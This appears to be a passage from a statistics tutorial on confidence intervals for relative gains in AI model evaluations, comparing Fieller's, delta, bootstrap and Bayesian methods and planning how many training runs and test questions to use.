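*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes intervals for relative improvements this way. It draws ten languages with replacement from the ten evaluated, uses the same draw for the method and the baseline, and repeats this 200,000 times. The many repetitions only remove noise from the computation, since there are still just ten observations, which allow 92,378 different draws. If the languages' results were normally distributed, the 95% intervals would have about 90% coverage. The intervals also reflect only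 the choice of languages, not variation between training runs.

With many observations and a precise baseline, the percentile bootstrap gives nearly the same limits as Fieller's method. The bootstrap fails when some redraws have a baseline score of zero. If a baseline gets 2 of 100 questions right, 13% of redraws contain no correct answer, so the ratio has no finite 97.5th percentile. Discarding these redraws gives a finite but misleading upper limit. For a new model with 10 of 100 right, that limit would be about 14, compared with 47 from the exact method for counts.

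Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, avoids this by bootstrapping Fieller's statistic $T$ instead of the ratio. Each redraw gives new means, variances and a covariance, from which we calculate

$$T^* = \frac{\bar y^* - \hat r\,\bar x^*}{\sqrt{V_y^* - 2\hat r C^* + \hat r^2 V_x^*}}.$$

The ratio $\hat r$ stays at its original measured value, and the 95th percentile of $|T^*|$ across redraws replaces the critical value $t$ in Fieller's formula. The resulting set can be unbounded, as any reliable method must sometimes allow. Von Luxburg and Franz warn against using separate critical values for positive and negative $T^*$, because the set can then be unbounded on one side only, which makes no sense if the sign of the denominator is uncertain.

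### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each pair of true scores is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. A computer draws many pairs from the posterior, divides one score by the other in each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the ratios. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this interval contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the prior and the statistical model are right.

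The Bayesian limits are essentially Fieller's if the prior is flat (all scores are equally plausible) and the baseline's score is clearly above zero. This is because the true ratio is below a candidate $r$ exactly when the new method's true score minus $r$ times the baseline's is negative, and the posterior probability of that depends only on $T(r)$.

*Percent Change Estimation in Large Scale Online Experiments* (Soriano, 2019) describes a Bayesian method developed at Google. The method uses flat priors for the average scores because choosing a prior for every experiment would be impractical. It also uses data on users from before the experiment, which made some intervals up to 50% narrower.

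The choice of prior matters much more when the baseline is near zero. Suppose the baseline gets 2 of 100 questions right and the new model gets 10, and we treat these as independent counts of rare events. A flat prior on each accuracy gives an interval of 1.2 to 19 for the score ratio. A prior that makes every order of magnitude equally plausible, so that an accuracy of 0.01% to 0.1% is as likely as one of 1% to 10%, gives 1.4 to 43. The lower limit changes little, but the upper limit more than doubles.

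### Why a noisy baseline separates the methods

The quantity $g = t^2V_x/\bar x^2$, which determines whether Fieller's interval is finite, also measures how far it is from the delta method's. Written in terms of $g$, Fieller's limits are

$$\frac{1}{1-g}\left[\hat r - g\frac{C}{V_x} \pm \frac{t}{\bar x}\sqrt{V_y - 2\hat r C + \hat r^2V_x - g\left(V_y - \frac{C^2}{V_x}\right)}\,\right].$$

Setting $g$ to zero reduces Fieller's formula to the delta method's. In the running example, $g$ is 0.006, which moves the centre of the interval from 15.0% to 15.4% and hardly changes its width.

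The last column of the next table shows what happens when $g$ is close to 1. It uses data that Franz reanalysed from a study of retinal nerve cells with only three pairs of measurements. The measured ratio is 1.88 and $g$ is 0.985.

| Method | Running example, relative gain | Retina study, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller | 6.9% to 24.0% | −0.02 to 499 |
| Delta | 6.5% to 23.5% | −1.9 to 5.6 |
| Log of the ratio | 6.8% to 23.8% | 0.25 to 14 |
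| Zero-variance | 7.4% to 22.6% | −0.03 to 3.8 |
| Index | about 6% to 25%, for these questions only | −1.8 to 6.4 |

The delta method can also contradict the test of the difference between the scores, which Fieller's method cannot. On the earlier hard benchmark, the scores are 2% and 10%, with independent standard errors of 1 and 2 points, so the difference is 3.6 standard errors above zero. Yet the delta interval for the score ratio is −0.3 to 10.3, which includes a ratio of 1, meaning no improvement. The log interval, 1.7 to 14, excludes 1, but its upper limit is far below Fieller's 250.

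### What the simulations found

Franz simulated 20 or 500 pairs of normally distributed measurements with varying amounts of noise. In every case, Fieller's intervals contained the true ratio about 95% of the time, and Hwang's bootstrap did equally well. The delta method and a standard bootstrap were accurate when the denominator was usually significantly different from zero, and failed otherwise. The zero-variance method failed whenever the denominator had more noise relative to its mean than the numerator did, even if both were precise.

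The index method got worse with more data, as expected from a bias that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Franz found it reliable with 20 pairs if the standard deviation of individual denominator values was below 100% of their mean. With 500 pairs, the limit fell to 3%. The baseline runs in the running example have a standard deviation of 5% of their mean, so they would exceed that limit in a study with 500 runs.

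Soriano's simulations seem to show that the choice of method hardly matters. They modeled online experiments with 100,000 users per group and true gains from 0% to 10%, with 10,000 datasets for each gain. One version measured whether people used a product, and the other measured how long they used it.

| Method | Coverage, use or no use | Coverage, time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller | 95.3% | 95.3% |
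| Index | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Delta | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Bayesian, without earlier data | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Bayesian, with earlier data | 95.2% | 95.1% |

With so many users, the baseline's standard error was about 1% of its average or less, so the close agreement is what $g$ predicts. That agreement does not extend to a baseline measured with a few training runs or on a hard benchmark.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, simulated smaller samples, with 10,000 datasets per setting. With 20 observations per group, Fieller's coverage was 94.0–95.6% and the delta method's was 93.2–94.2%, depending on the type of data. With 200 or more, both were close to 95%. They recommend the delta method because it is simpler and Fieller's advantage is small in large datasets.

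The critical value explains part of the gap in the small samples. The delta intervals used 1.96, which is too small for 20 observations per group. For normally distributed data, using 1.96 with 38 degrees of freedom gives 94.3% coverage, close to the 94.2% that Deng and colleagues found. With five runs per method and about 8 degrees of freedom, coverage would drop to 91%. A researcher with few runs therefore gains more from using the right critical value than from replacing the delta method with Fieller's.

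Deng and colleagues also recommend correcting the ratio for its upward bias, but their published algorithm adds the correction instead of subtracting it. In the running example, the correction is less than 0.1 percentage points.

Derumigny and colleagues tested denominators much closer to zero, using simulated normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and reducing the denominator's true mean from 0.75 to 0.01. At 0.01, the delta method needed more than 300,000 observations for its coverage to approach 95%. The percentile bootstrap did much better when the denominator was small, probably because its interval can be asymmetric. In large samples, the two methods have almost the same theoretical guarantees.

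### Choosing a method

The published rules of thumb compare the baseline's standard error with its score. Franz accepts the delta method and the standard bootstrap if the standard error is below a third of the score, while Soriano suggests a fifth. Derumigny and colleagues' result supports the stricter rule, since 300,000 observations make the standard error about 18% of a mean of 0.01.

Total coverage also doesn't show whether an interval tends to be too high or too low. A 95% interval should miss 2.5% of the time in each direction. The next table gives the actual rates when all the noise is in the baseline's score and the critical value is 1.96.

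| Baseline's standard error, share of score | $g$ | Delta: true ratio above the interval | Delta: below | Log: above | Log: below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 3.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 6.6% | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 33% | 0.43 | 8.8% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |

At 10%, the delta method's total coverage is still 95%, but in more than nine tenths of its misses the true ratio is above the upper limit. This makes the method unsafe for claims such as "at most twice as good". The log interval's misses are split more evenly between the two sides in every row.

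A reasonable rule is to use the delta method if the baseline's standard error is up to 5% of its score, the log interval or Fieller's method between 5% and 20%, and only Fieller's method above that. With few runs, the critical value is larger than 1.96, so it is better to apply the rule to $g$, with limits of 0.01 and 0.15 instead of 5% and 20%. The running example has a standard error of 3.7% of the score and a $g$ of 0.006, so the delta method is good enough. For the fraction of a gap closed, the denominator is the gap instead of the baseline's score, and its standard error is often above 20% of the gap.

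Fieller's method needs the same inputs as the delta method, so software can use it every time. The rule is more useful to readers deciding whether to trust a published delta-method interval.

### When Fieller's method fails too

Fieller's method requires the mean scores, not the individual results, to be roughly normally distributed. Von Luxburg and Franz tested it with skewed data and found that its nominal 90% intervals had about the right coverage even with 20 observations. Hwang's bootstrap has a theoretical advantage for skewed data, but in these simulations its coverage was slightly too low, while Fieller's was slightly too high. Von Luxburg and Franz recommend Fieller's method over any bootstrap in such cases.

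Coverage fell below 20% for both methods when the data had tails heavy enough to make the variance infinite. Accuracies cannot have infinite variance because they lie between 0% and 100%. The danger for AI evaluations is instead that a few training runs fail completely while the rest are nearly identical.

For example, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PowerStep*, compared AdamW, the standard method for updating a model's weights during training, with PowerStep, which needs less memory. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-2 five times with each method and measured the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

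| Method | Final losses of the five runs | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.71, 2.72, 2.75, 6.76, 6.77 | 4.34 | 0.99 |
| PowerStep | 2.71, 2.72, 2.72, 2.72, 2.73 | 2.72 | 0.004 |

Three AdamW runs ended at about 2.7 and two failed, and none ended near the mean of 4.34. Any single figure for PowerStep's advantage depends on how the two failed runs are handled.

| Comparison | Reduction in loss with PowerStep |
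|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 37% |
| Average of per-run ratios (index method) | 24% |
| Ratio of medians | 1.1% |
| Ratio of means without the failed runs | 0.2% |

The paper's main comparison, with one run per method, even puts AdamW slightly ahead, at 2.711 against 2.717.

Fieller's interval for the ratio of means ranges from a 62% lower loss with PowerStep to a 71% higher one. Readers can at least see the uncertainty from its width, but the same method can give a narrow and badly wrong interval. Suppose one in ten AdamW runs fails, so that the true mean loss is about 3.13. In 59% of five-run experiments, no run fails. The measured mean is then about 2.73 with a tiny standard error, and the interval misses the true ratio. Coverage is therefore at most 41%, and readers can't detect the problem from the five scores.

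A conservative fallback is to compute a 97.5% interval for each mean, then divide the new model's lower limit by the baseline's upper limit, and the new model's upper limit by the baseline's lower limit. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that the resulting interval covers the true ratio at least 95% of the time if the separate intervals are valid. In the running example, however, the interval is wide enough, from −2% to 36%, that it no longer excludes zero. This method also doesn't solve the problem of unseen failures, because in that case the interval for the baseline's mean is itself wrong.

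### Reporting failures separately

The comparison is clearer when split into two questions: how often training fails, and how good the model is when it succeeds. AdamW failed in two of five runs and PowerStep in none. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the failure rates are 5% to 85% for AdamW and 0% to 52% for PowerStep. If both methods were equally likely to fail and two of the ten runs failed, both failures would be AdamW runs 22% of the time. The data therefore suggest that PowerStep is more stable, but do not establish it. Among the successful runs, the losses differ by 0.005, less than half the standard error of that difference.

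The two answers matter for different decisions. A laboratory that notices failures early and restarts can tolerate a high failure rate, because a 40% rate means an average of 1.7 attempts per successful run. If it can make only one attempt, the failure rate matters far more than a 0.2% difference in loss. Researchers need to define failure before seeing the results, or they could label any disappointing run a failure. Lu and colleagues count final losses above 4 as high, a threshold they call descriptive, and they keep both failed runs in their published averages.

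A median is less sensitive to failures than a mean, but with five runs it can still change abruptly. AdamW's median loss is 2.75, the highest loss among its successful runs. One more failure would have raised the median to 6.76. If the true failure rate is 40%, the median is a failed run in 32% of five-run experiments.

Bootstrapping cannot supply the missing information, because it only resamples the runs that happened. If none of the five AdamW runs had failed, no resample would contain a failure. With the actual runs, the resampled AdamW means fall into six clusters, one for each number of failures from zero to five. The percentile interval for the ratio of mean losses extends from a 54% lower mean loss with PowerStep to almost no difference, much narrower than Fieller's interval.

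Five runs are too few for the percentile bootstrap, even if scores are normally distributed. It understates the variance by a fifth and doesn't widen the interval to allow for the small sample, so a nominal 95% interval for one method's mean contains the true mean only about 85% of the time. Franz found that coverage was slightly too low for all bootstrap methods, including Hwang's, with fewer than 15 observations.

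*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) plans a bootstrap of this kind to compare two ways of compressing a model. It resamples five seeds, which select the compression's calibration data, and then resamples the test questions within each chosen seed. If the questions are resampled separately for each seed, the procedure also understates question noise, because all five seeds share the same test. The plan requires the standard deviation between seeds and the standard error from the questions to be reported separately.

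For the median, the bootstrap interval from five runs is the range from the lowest score to the highest. That range contains the true median in 93.75% of experiments, whatever the distribution of the scores, because it misses only if all five runs fall on the same side of it. Five runs therefore cannot give a 95% interval for a median without further assumptions. With six runs, the range covers the median in 96.9% of experiments.

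## Deciding how many training runs and test questions are needed

In the running example, five training runs per method and 1,000 questions gave a relative gain of 15%, with an interval from 6.9% to 24.0%. Adding runs, questions or answers per question narrows this interval, but each reduces only part of the noise. The table shows the typical Fieller interval for different designs, assuming the measured variances equal the true ones.

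| Runs per method | Questions | Answers per question | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | −3.4% to 37.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.7% to 27.8% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.9% to 24.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 8.9% to 21.6% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.9% to 20.4% |
| unlimited | 1,000 | 1 | 11.1% to 19.2% |
| 5 | 250 | 1 | 3.3% to 28.6% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 1 | 8.0% to 22.5% |
| 5 | unlimited | 1 | 8.4% to 22.1% |
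| 5 | 1,000 | 4 | 7.5% to 23.2% |
| 5 | 1,000 | unlimited | 7.7% to 22.9% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1 | 10.2% to 20.1% |

Increasing the number of runs per method from two to five narrows the confidence interval from 41 percentage points to 17, while going from ten to twenty narrows it by only about 2 points. Because all runs answer the same questions, adding runs can't bring the width below 8 points. Beyond about 14 runs per method, the choice of questions contributes more variance than the training seeds. With five runs per method, the seeds contribute more than half of the variance once the test has more than about 800 questions.

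Extra answers narrow the interval least here, even under the table's assumption that all the interaction between runs and questions is answer noise. Doubling the runs and quadrupling the questions gives a slightly narrower interval than quadrupling the runs alone.

Large tests can still be noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's score fluctuates between checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Adding questions improved benchmarks up to about 1,000 questions, but some hardly improved after that. The largest of six benchmarks, with about 30,000 machine-written questions, was the noisiest. A sample of just 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a science test, was less noisy.

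### Dividing a budget between training and testing

Kalibera and Jones derived a rule for dividing a fixed budget between levels of repetition. In their experiments on program speed, they could either recompile a program or measure the same compiled program more often. The equivalent choice for AI models is between training again and testing each trained model on more questions.

Suppose each run answers its own set of $n$ questions, and one training run costs as much as $c$ answers. Then $R$ runs cost $R(c+n)$, and the variance of their mean score is $(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{result}}/n)/R$, where $\sigma^2_{\text{result}}$ is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result within a run. For a fixed budget, the variance is therefore proportional to

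$$\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{result}}}{n}\right)(c+n),$$

which is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{result}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}}.$$

The best number of questions per run rises with the cost of training and falls as the variance between runs grows. It does not depend on the budget, so a laboratory with more money should add training runs and keep the number of questions per run the same. In the running example, the test-question variance is 0.24 and the training-run variance is 0.0003. If training a model costs as much as 10,000 answers, each run should be tested on about 2,800 questions. If it costs as much as a million answers, each run should be tested on about 28,000.

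Kalibera and Jones illustrate the rule with three compiled programs, two executions of each and two measurements per execution. The estimated variance between executions is negative, so they drop that level and run each program once. Each execution needs a warm-up that takes as long as ten measurements. The variances are 12.7 within programs and 0.4 between them, so the rule gives $\sqrt{10 \times 12.7/0.4}$, or about 18 measurements per program. Three programs are far too few to estimate the variance between programs reliably. For real experiments, they suggest starting with about 30 repetitions at each level, which is more training runs than most laboratories can afford.

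With more than two levels, the rule applies only to pairs of neighbouring levels. Knopov and Shvai analysed the 25 MultiBERTs, each fine-tuned with five seeds. The pretraining seed caused 38% of the variance between runs on two language tasks and 13% on a third. If pretraining took as much compute as 1,000 fine-tuning runs, the best number of fine-tuning runs per pretrained model would be $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.62/0.38}$, or about 40, on the first two tasks and about 82 on the third.

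The rule needs adjusting for most AI evaluations because all runs share one test. If the test is fixed, researchers can't reduce its question noise, so the rule determines only how many answers to sample. With an answer variance of 0.10, if training a run costs as much as sampling 10,000 answers, researchers should sample about 1,800 answers per run, or roughly two per question. If training costs as much as sampling a million answers, they should sample about 18 per question, which adds less than 2% to the cost of the run.

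If researchers can add questions to a shared test, the best number of questions is higher than the rule gives, because each new question also reduces noise that retraining cannot remove. But the rule minimizes the variance and ignores the critical value. If one training run takes as much compute as 10,000 answers, four runs on 3,750 questions take the same total compute as five runs on 1,000. The variance is 18% lower with four runs, but the interval is equally wide because the critical value rises from 2.14 to 2.36. With so few runs, keeping the fifth run is better than following the rule exactly.

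### Why two or three runs say little

The next table gives the margin of error for the difference between two methods on these exact 1,000 questions, assuming single-run scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Runs per method | Critical value | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | ±8.6 |
| 3 | 2.78 | ±4.5 |
| 5 | 2.31 | ±2.9 |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±1.9 |
| 20 | 2.02 | ±1.3 |

With two runs per method, a 6-point gain is well within the margin of error. A third run per method nearly halves that margin, mostly by lowering the critical value.

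A few runs are also a poor basis for planning, because the true standard deviation can be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the one measured in three runs. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so if you calculate from three runs that you need ten, the number you actually need could be anything from 3 to almost 400.

Three runs per model can still be enough if the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds. Pant and colleagues compared two language models, each trained three times, by bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a reference text. The scores differed by 0.042, while the standard deviations between seeds were only 0.001 and 0.003. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.035 to 0.049, was far from zero.

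### A three-seed test that cannot reach significance

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a cautious protocol for laboratories whose budgets allow only a few training runs. Researchers train the baseline and the new version with the same three seeds and calculate the difference in accuracy for each seed. They may claim an improvement only if a 95% bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a *p*-value below 0.05.

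Du tested this protocol on six changes to image and news classifiers, with average gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points. Five of the six bootstrap intervals were above zero, but no *p*-value was below 0.24, and none of the gains counted as significant under the protocol.

This result comes from using three seeds. The sign-flip test assumes that without a real effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. It tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three differences have eight sign combinations. Even when the new version wins with all three seeds, the all-positive and all-negative combinations both count, so the *p*-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Du's values are 0.24 because the software draws combinations at random instead of listing all eight.

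A gain of 50 points would therefore fail too. Du describes the strictness as a deliberate guard against exaggerated claims, but a test that no gain can pass gives no information about small gains. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with five the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so detecting any effect takes at least six.

The bootstrap interval has the opposite flaw, because averages of redrawn differences can never fall outside the range of the three observed ones. If the differences have a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true value in only 75% of experiments. For three pairs, a t-interval with a critical value of 4.30 is a better choice. It can exclude zero when the gain is large and consistent, but it assumes the differences are normally distributed.

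Du's check for false alarms is also uninformative. It compared two identical models trained with the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero.

### Showing that two methods are equally good

With two or three training runs, almost any difference is non-significant, so a non-significant difference is very little evidence that a new method is "on par" with the old one, although researchers often draw that conclusion. An equivalence test is a better way to support it. Researchers choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.01 and 0.01.

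Knopov and Shvai worked out how many runs this requires. If run scores have a variance of $\tau^2$ and the margin is $\delta$, an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two truly equal methods requires about

$$R \ge \frac{2\tau^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 17.1\,\frac{\tau^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. For small numbers of runs, they replace the normal critical values with those of the t-distribution. For a claim about a fixed benchmark, $\tau^2$ is just the variance of the run scores, and adding a separate term for question noise would inflate the number. On SST-2, a test of recognizing whether a sentence is positive or negative, it would give 20 runs instead of 5.

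They applied this to an earlier study by Knopov, which trained an image model twice with each of two methods. The average scores at spotting unfamiliar images were 0.702 and 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. This interval extends beyond the equivalence margin of 0.01, so the study could not show that the methods were equivalent. Given the measured noise, it had about a 3% chance of doing so even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method if they were identical, and 42 if the true difference equalled the observed 0.0056.

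The figure of 12 is uncertain because it comes from a standard deviation estimated from four runs. The corresponding interval for the number of runs extends from 4 into the thousands, and Knopov and Shvai treat 12 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

They checked the formula on 270 simulated settings that varied the seed noise, the number of runs, the typical score and the true difference, with 2,000 experiments per setting. With at least five runs and a predicted chance of at least 20%, the prediction was within 2.5 percentage points of the simulated rate. It was unreliable with two or three runs, so they advise using five runs whenever the formula gives a smaller number.

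The number of runs needed varies by benchmark. For a margin of one accuracy point, the formula gives 5 runs on SST-2, where the MultiBERTs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 6.1 points and the formula gives 636 runs. Knopov and Shvai also compared two pairs of settings for small image networks. In both comparisons, ten matched pairs of runs showed equivalence within one point. Using only two of the ten pairs would have shown it 2–4% of the time, and using five, 7–9% of the time.

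### Planning with an uncertain pilot

The formula needs a value for $\tau^2$, which usually comes from a small pilot experiment. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach on 1,000 copies of an image network that differed only in their seed. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, put its variance into the formula, and then drew fresh runs for the main experiment. They aimed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence but got 66% and 60% for two margins. In two thirds of the pilots, the formula gave fewer runs than needed.

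They therefore recommend planning with the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance. This means multiplying the pilot variance by 1.74 for a pilot of five runs per method, or by 2.43 for three. In their test, this adjustment raised the success rates to 80% and 78% at about one and a half times the cost. The pilot runs stay out of the final analysis, because otherwise their results would influence both the sample size and the conclusion.

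This does not protect against rare failures. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. If one training run in ten fails, 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Planning for a ratio instead of a difference

Researchers need the same number of runs to show that a gain is above zero whether they report it in points or as a percentage, because Fieller's test of whether the ratio equals 1 is the same as the ordinary test of whether the difference equals zero.

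Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, seem to contradict this. They study online experiments with separate groups of users and replace the factor 2 in the usual formula with one plus the squared ratio of the two averages. A 10% gain then requires 10.5% more data, and a 20% gain requires 22% more. In their simulation with a baseline of 60% and a gain of 10%, the usual formula gave 1,017 users per group and a 77% chance of detecting the gain, while theirs gave 1,124 users and an 81% chance. But they tested the gain with the delta method, whose standard error is larger when the ratio is above 1. With Fieller's method, the extra users would not be needed to detect the gain.

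The larger factor does matter when the aim is a narrow interval. Suppose we want the relative gain to within $\pm w$. From the delta method, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$R = \frac{(1+r^2)\,s^2}{(\bar{x}w/t)^2 - q},$$

where $r$ is the expected score ratio, $s^2$ is the variance between run scores and $q$ is the part of the variance that comes from the shared questions. In the running example, $s^2$ is 0.0004 and $q$ is 0.000068. A margin of ±5 percentage points requires 26 runs on 1,000 questions but only 10 on 4,000. A margin of ±4 is impossible on 1,000 questions, because the question noise alone exceeds it and the bottom of the fraction is negative.

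Planning for a threshold works the same way. If a laboratory adopts a method only when the whole interval is above a 5% gain, the quantity to test is the new score minus 1.05 times the baseline score. If the true gain is 15%, five runs give about a 70% chance of meeting this requirement, and seven give about 82%. If the true gain is 10%, the chance stays below 75% with 1,000 questions, no matter how many runs the laboratory adds.

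To test equivalence, we convert the relative margin to points by multiplying it by the baseline's score. A margin of 2% on a baseline of 40% is 0.8 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, showing equivalence on these exact questions would require about 107 runs per method.

The plan must also make the denominator precise enough. Ignoring seed noise, a baseline model that scores 40% needs only about 40 questions for its standard error to fall to 20% of its score, while one that scores 2% needs more than 1,200.

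### When there is only one training run

Developers usually train their largest models only once, and a single run is not enough to estimate seed noise. Suppose the baseline and the new method in the running example had one run each and still scored 40% and 46%.

The safest option is to restrict the claim to the two trained models. If we include only question and answer noise, the interval for the relative gain is 6.9% to 23.9%. This interval assumes nothing about seeds, but it shows only that one trained model is better than the other, and that difference could be due to luck in training.

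A second option is to estimate the seed noise from smaller models. If scores from repeated runs of smaller versions have a standard deviation of 1.7 points beyond question and answer noise, including this in the uncertainty of both models' scores widens the interval to between 0.6% and 31.9%. This calculation treats the estimate as exact and assumes it also holds for the large models.

Heineman and colleagues provide indirect evidence on that assumption from four sizes of the OLMo 2 model, between about 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the standard deviation of the scores over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it fell from 15.3% for the smallest model to 2.4% for the largest, probably in part because the smallest model's scores were low. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6%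 and 1.2%, in order of increasing model size. A noise estimate from a small model can therefore be too high or too low for a large one.

A third option is to estimate the variance between training runs from how much the large model's own scores fluctuate between checkpoints. To test this, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and another ten with different data orders, using about 23,000 GPU-hours. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with a squared correlation across benchmarks of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

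Checkpoint noise and seed noise can be highly correlated and still differ in size. If seed noise were always three times the checkpoint noise, the correlation would be perfect, but using checkpoint noise directly would make the interval far too narrow. Two runs may also settle at different levels, even if each fluctuates only slightly. Checkpoint noise is therefore more useful for finding noisy benchmarks than for calculating an interval. To use it for an interval, researchers would have to measure its ratio to seed noise in smaller models and assume that the ratio is the same in the larger model.

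The measurement also requires enough checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints nearly always gave a standard deviation within 20% of the true value, but they took those 20 from the same 30 checkpoints that defined the true value. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the chance of being within 20% is about 78%. Neighbouring checkpoints are also not fully independent, because each continues the training of the last.

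The last option is to calculate how large the seed noise would have to be to erase the gain. If the scores differ by $d$ and the standard error of that difference from questions and answers is $\mathrm{SE}$, the gain stays significant as long as the standard deviation between seeds is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d/1.96)^2 - \mathrm{SE}^2}{2}}.$$

With a difference of 6 points and a standard error of 1.6, the limit on the seed standard deviation is 1.8 points. This calculation assumes that seed noise is equal and independent in both methods, but it requires no estimate of the noise's size. Readers have to judge whether a seed standard deviation of 1.8 points is plausible for the benchmark. The MultiBERTs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on SST-2, well below the limit, and 6.1 points on RTE, more than three times the limit.

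## Reporting a relative gain and checking one that others report

Readers can check a relative gain only if the report gives them enough information to recalculate it. For the running example, one paragraph is enough:

> The baseline answered 40.0% of the 1,000 questions correctly and the new method 46.0%. The difference is 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1) and the relative gain is 15% (6.9% to 24.0%). We trained each method five times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time, and tested all ten models once on the same questions. The scores of single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Each method's mean score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the two means have a correlation of 0.5. These figures include variation from training seeds, sampled answers and the choice of questions. Training data, settings, prompt and hardware were the same for all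 runs. We used Fieller's method for the relative gain's interval and a critical value of 2.14 for both intervals. We tried no other methods and included every run.

| Item in the report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| both scores | taking 15% to mean 15 points, or 15% fewer errors |
| difference, with its interval | assuming that a large percentage means many more correct answers |
| interval for the gain itself | judging the gain by whether the two models' separate error bars overlap |
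| standard errors and correlation | treating the scores as independent, which would widen the interval to between 3.6% and 27.9% |
| what varied | applying an interval for two trained models to the methods that trained them |
| what stayed fixed | expecting the same gain with another prompt, dataset or type of GPU |
| numbers of runs and questions | counting 5,000 answers per method as 5,000 independent results |
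| method and critical value | comparing the interval with one that uses 1.96 or a different formula |
| methods tried and runs included | mistaking the best of many results for a typical one |

Listing every run's score takes little space and lets readers do all the calculations themselves. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains AI agents to develop machine-learning models, does this for two training methods with three seeds each. The older method's success rates were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The paper reports that the seeds changed the order of the tasks and the sampling of the agents' attempts, and that test results were not used to choose seeds or checkpoints. It also reports that all runs started from the same checkpoint, so the standard deviation leaves out variation from earlier training. The new method led by 20.8 points, a relative gain of 43%.

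A ± may also describe the difference between two methods instead of one method's score. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines its ± as the standard deviation of the paired differences across seeds and lists which results come from a single training run.

### Checking a published claim

Many papers give only a table of means and standard deviations. A reader can still calculate limits for the relative gain:

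1. Find both scores and the number of runs, and recompute the gain.
2. Find out what the ± means. Divide a standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs to get the standard error. If the paper doesn't say, treating the ± as a standard error is the cautious choice.
3. Take the critical value from the number of runs. It is 4.30 for three matched pairs and 2.78 for five.
4. Bound the covariance. It can't be below $-\mathrm{SE}_x\mathrm{SE}_y$ or above $\mathrm{SE}_x\mathrm{SE}_y$, which correspond to correlations of −1 and 1.
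5. Compute Fieller's interval at both extremes, and again with the actual covariance if the paper gives a statistic that reveals it.

At a correlation of −1, Fieller's limits for the score ratio simplify to

$$\frac{\bar y - t\,\mathrm{SE}_y}{\bar x + t\,\mathrm{SE}_x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar y + t\,\mathrm{SE}_y}{\bar x - t\,\mathrm{SE}_x}.$$

No other correlation gives a wider interval, so if this one supports the claim, the reader doesn't need to know the covariance.

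*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) has a suitable table. The paper compares seven optimizers, which are methods such as AdamW for updating a model's weights. One task was to train a 137-million-parameter language model on LM1B, a collection of news sentences. The table reports perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. AdamW reached 68.2 ± 0.8, and a newer optimizer called Muon reached 61.6 ± 0.5. According to the caption, the ± values are standard deviations over three seeds.

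Muon's perplexity is 9.7% lower than AdamW's. Dividing the standard deviations by the square root of 3 gives standard errors of 0.46 for AdamW and 0.29 for Muon.

| Correlation between the two means | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 5.1% to 14.0% |
| 0 | 0.54 | 6.4% to 12.8% |
| 0.87 | 0.25 | 8.3% to 11.0% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 8.8% to 10.5% |

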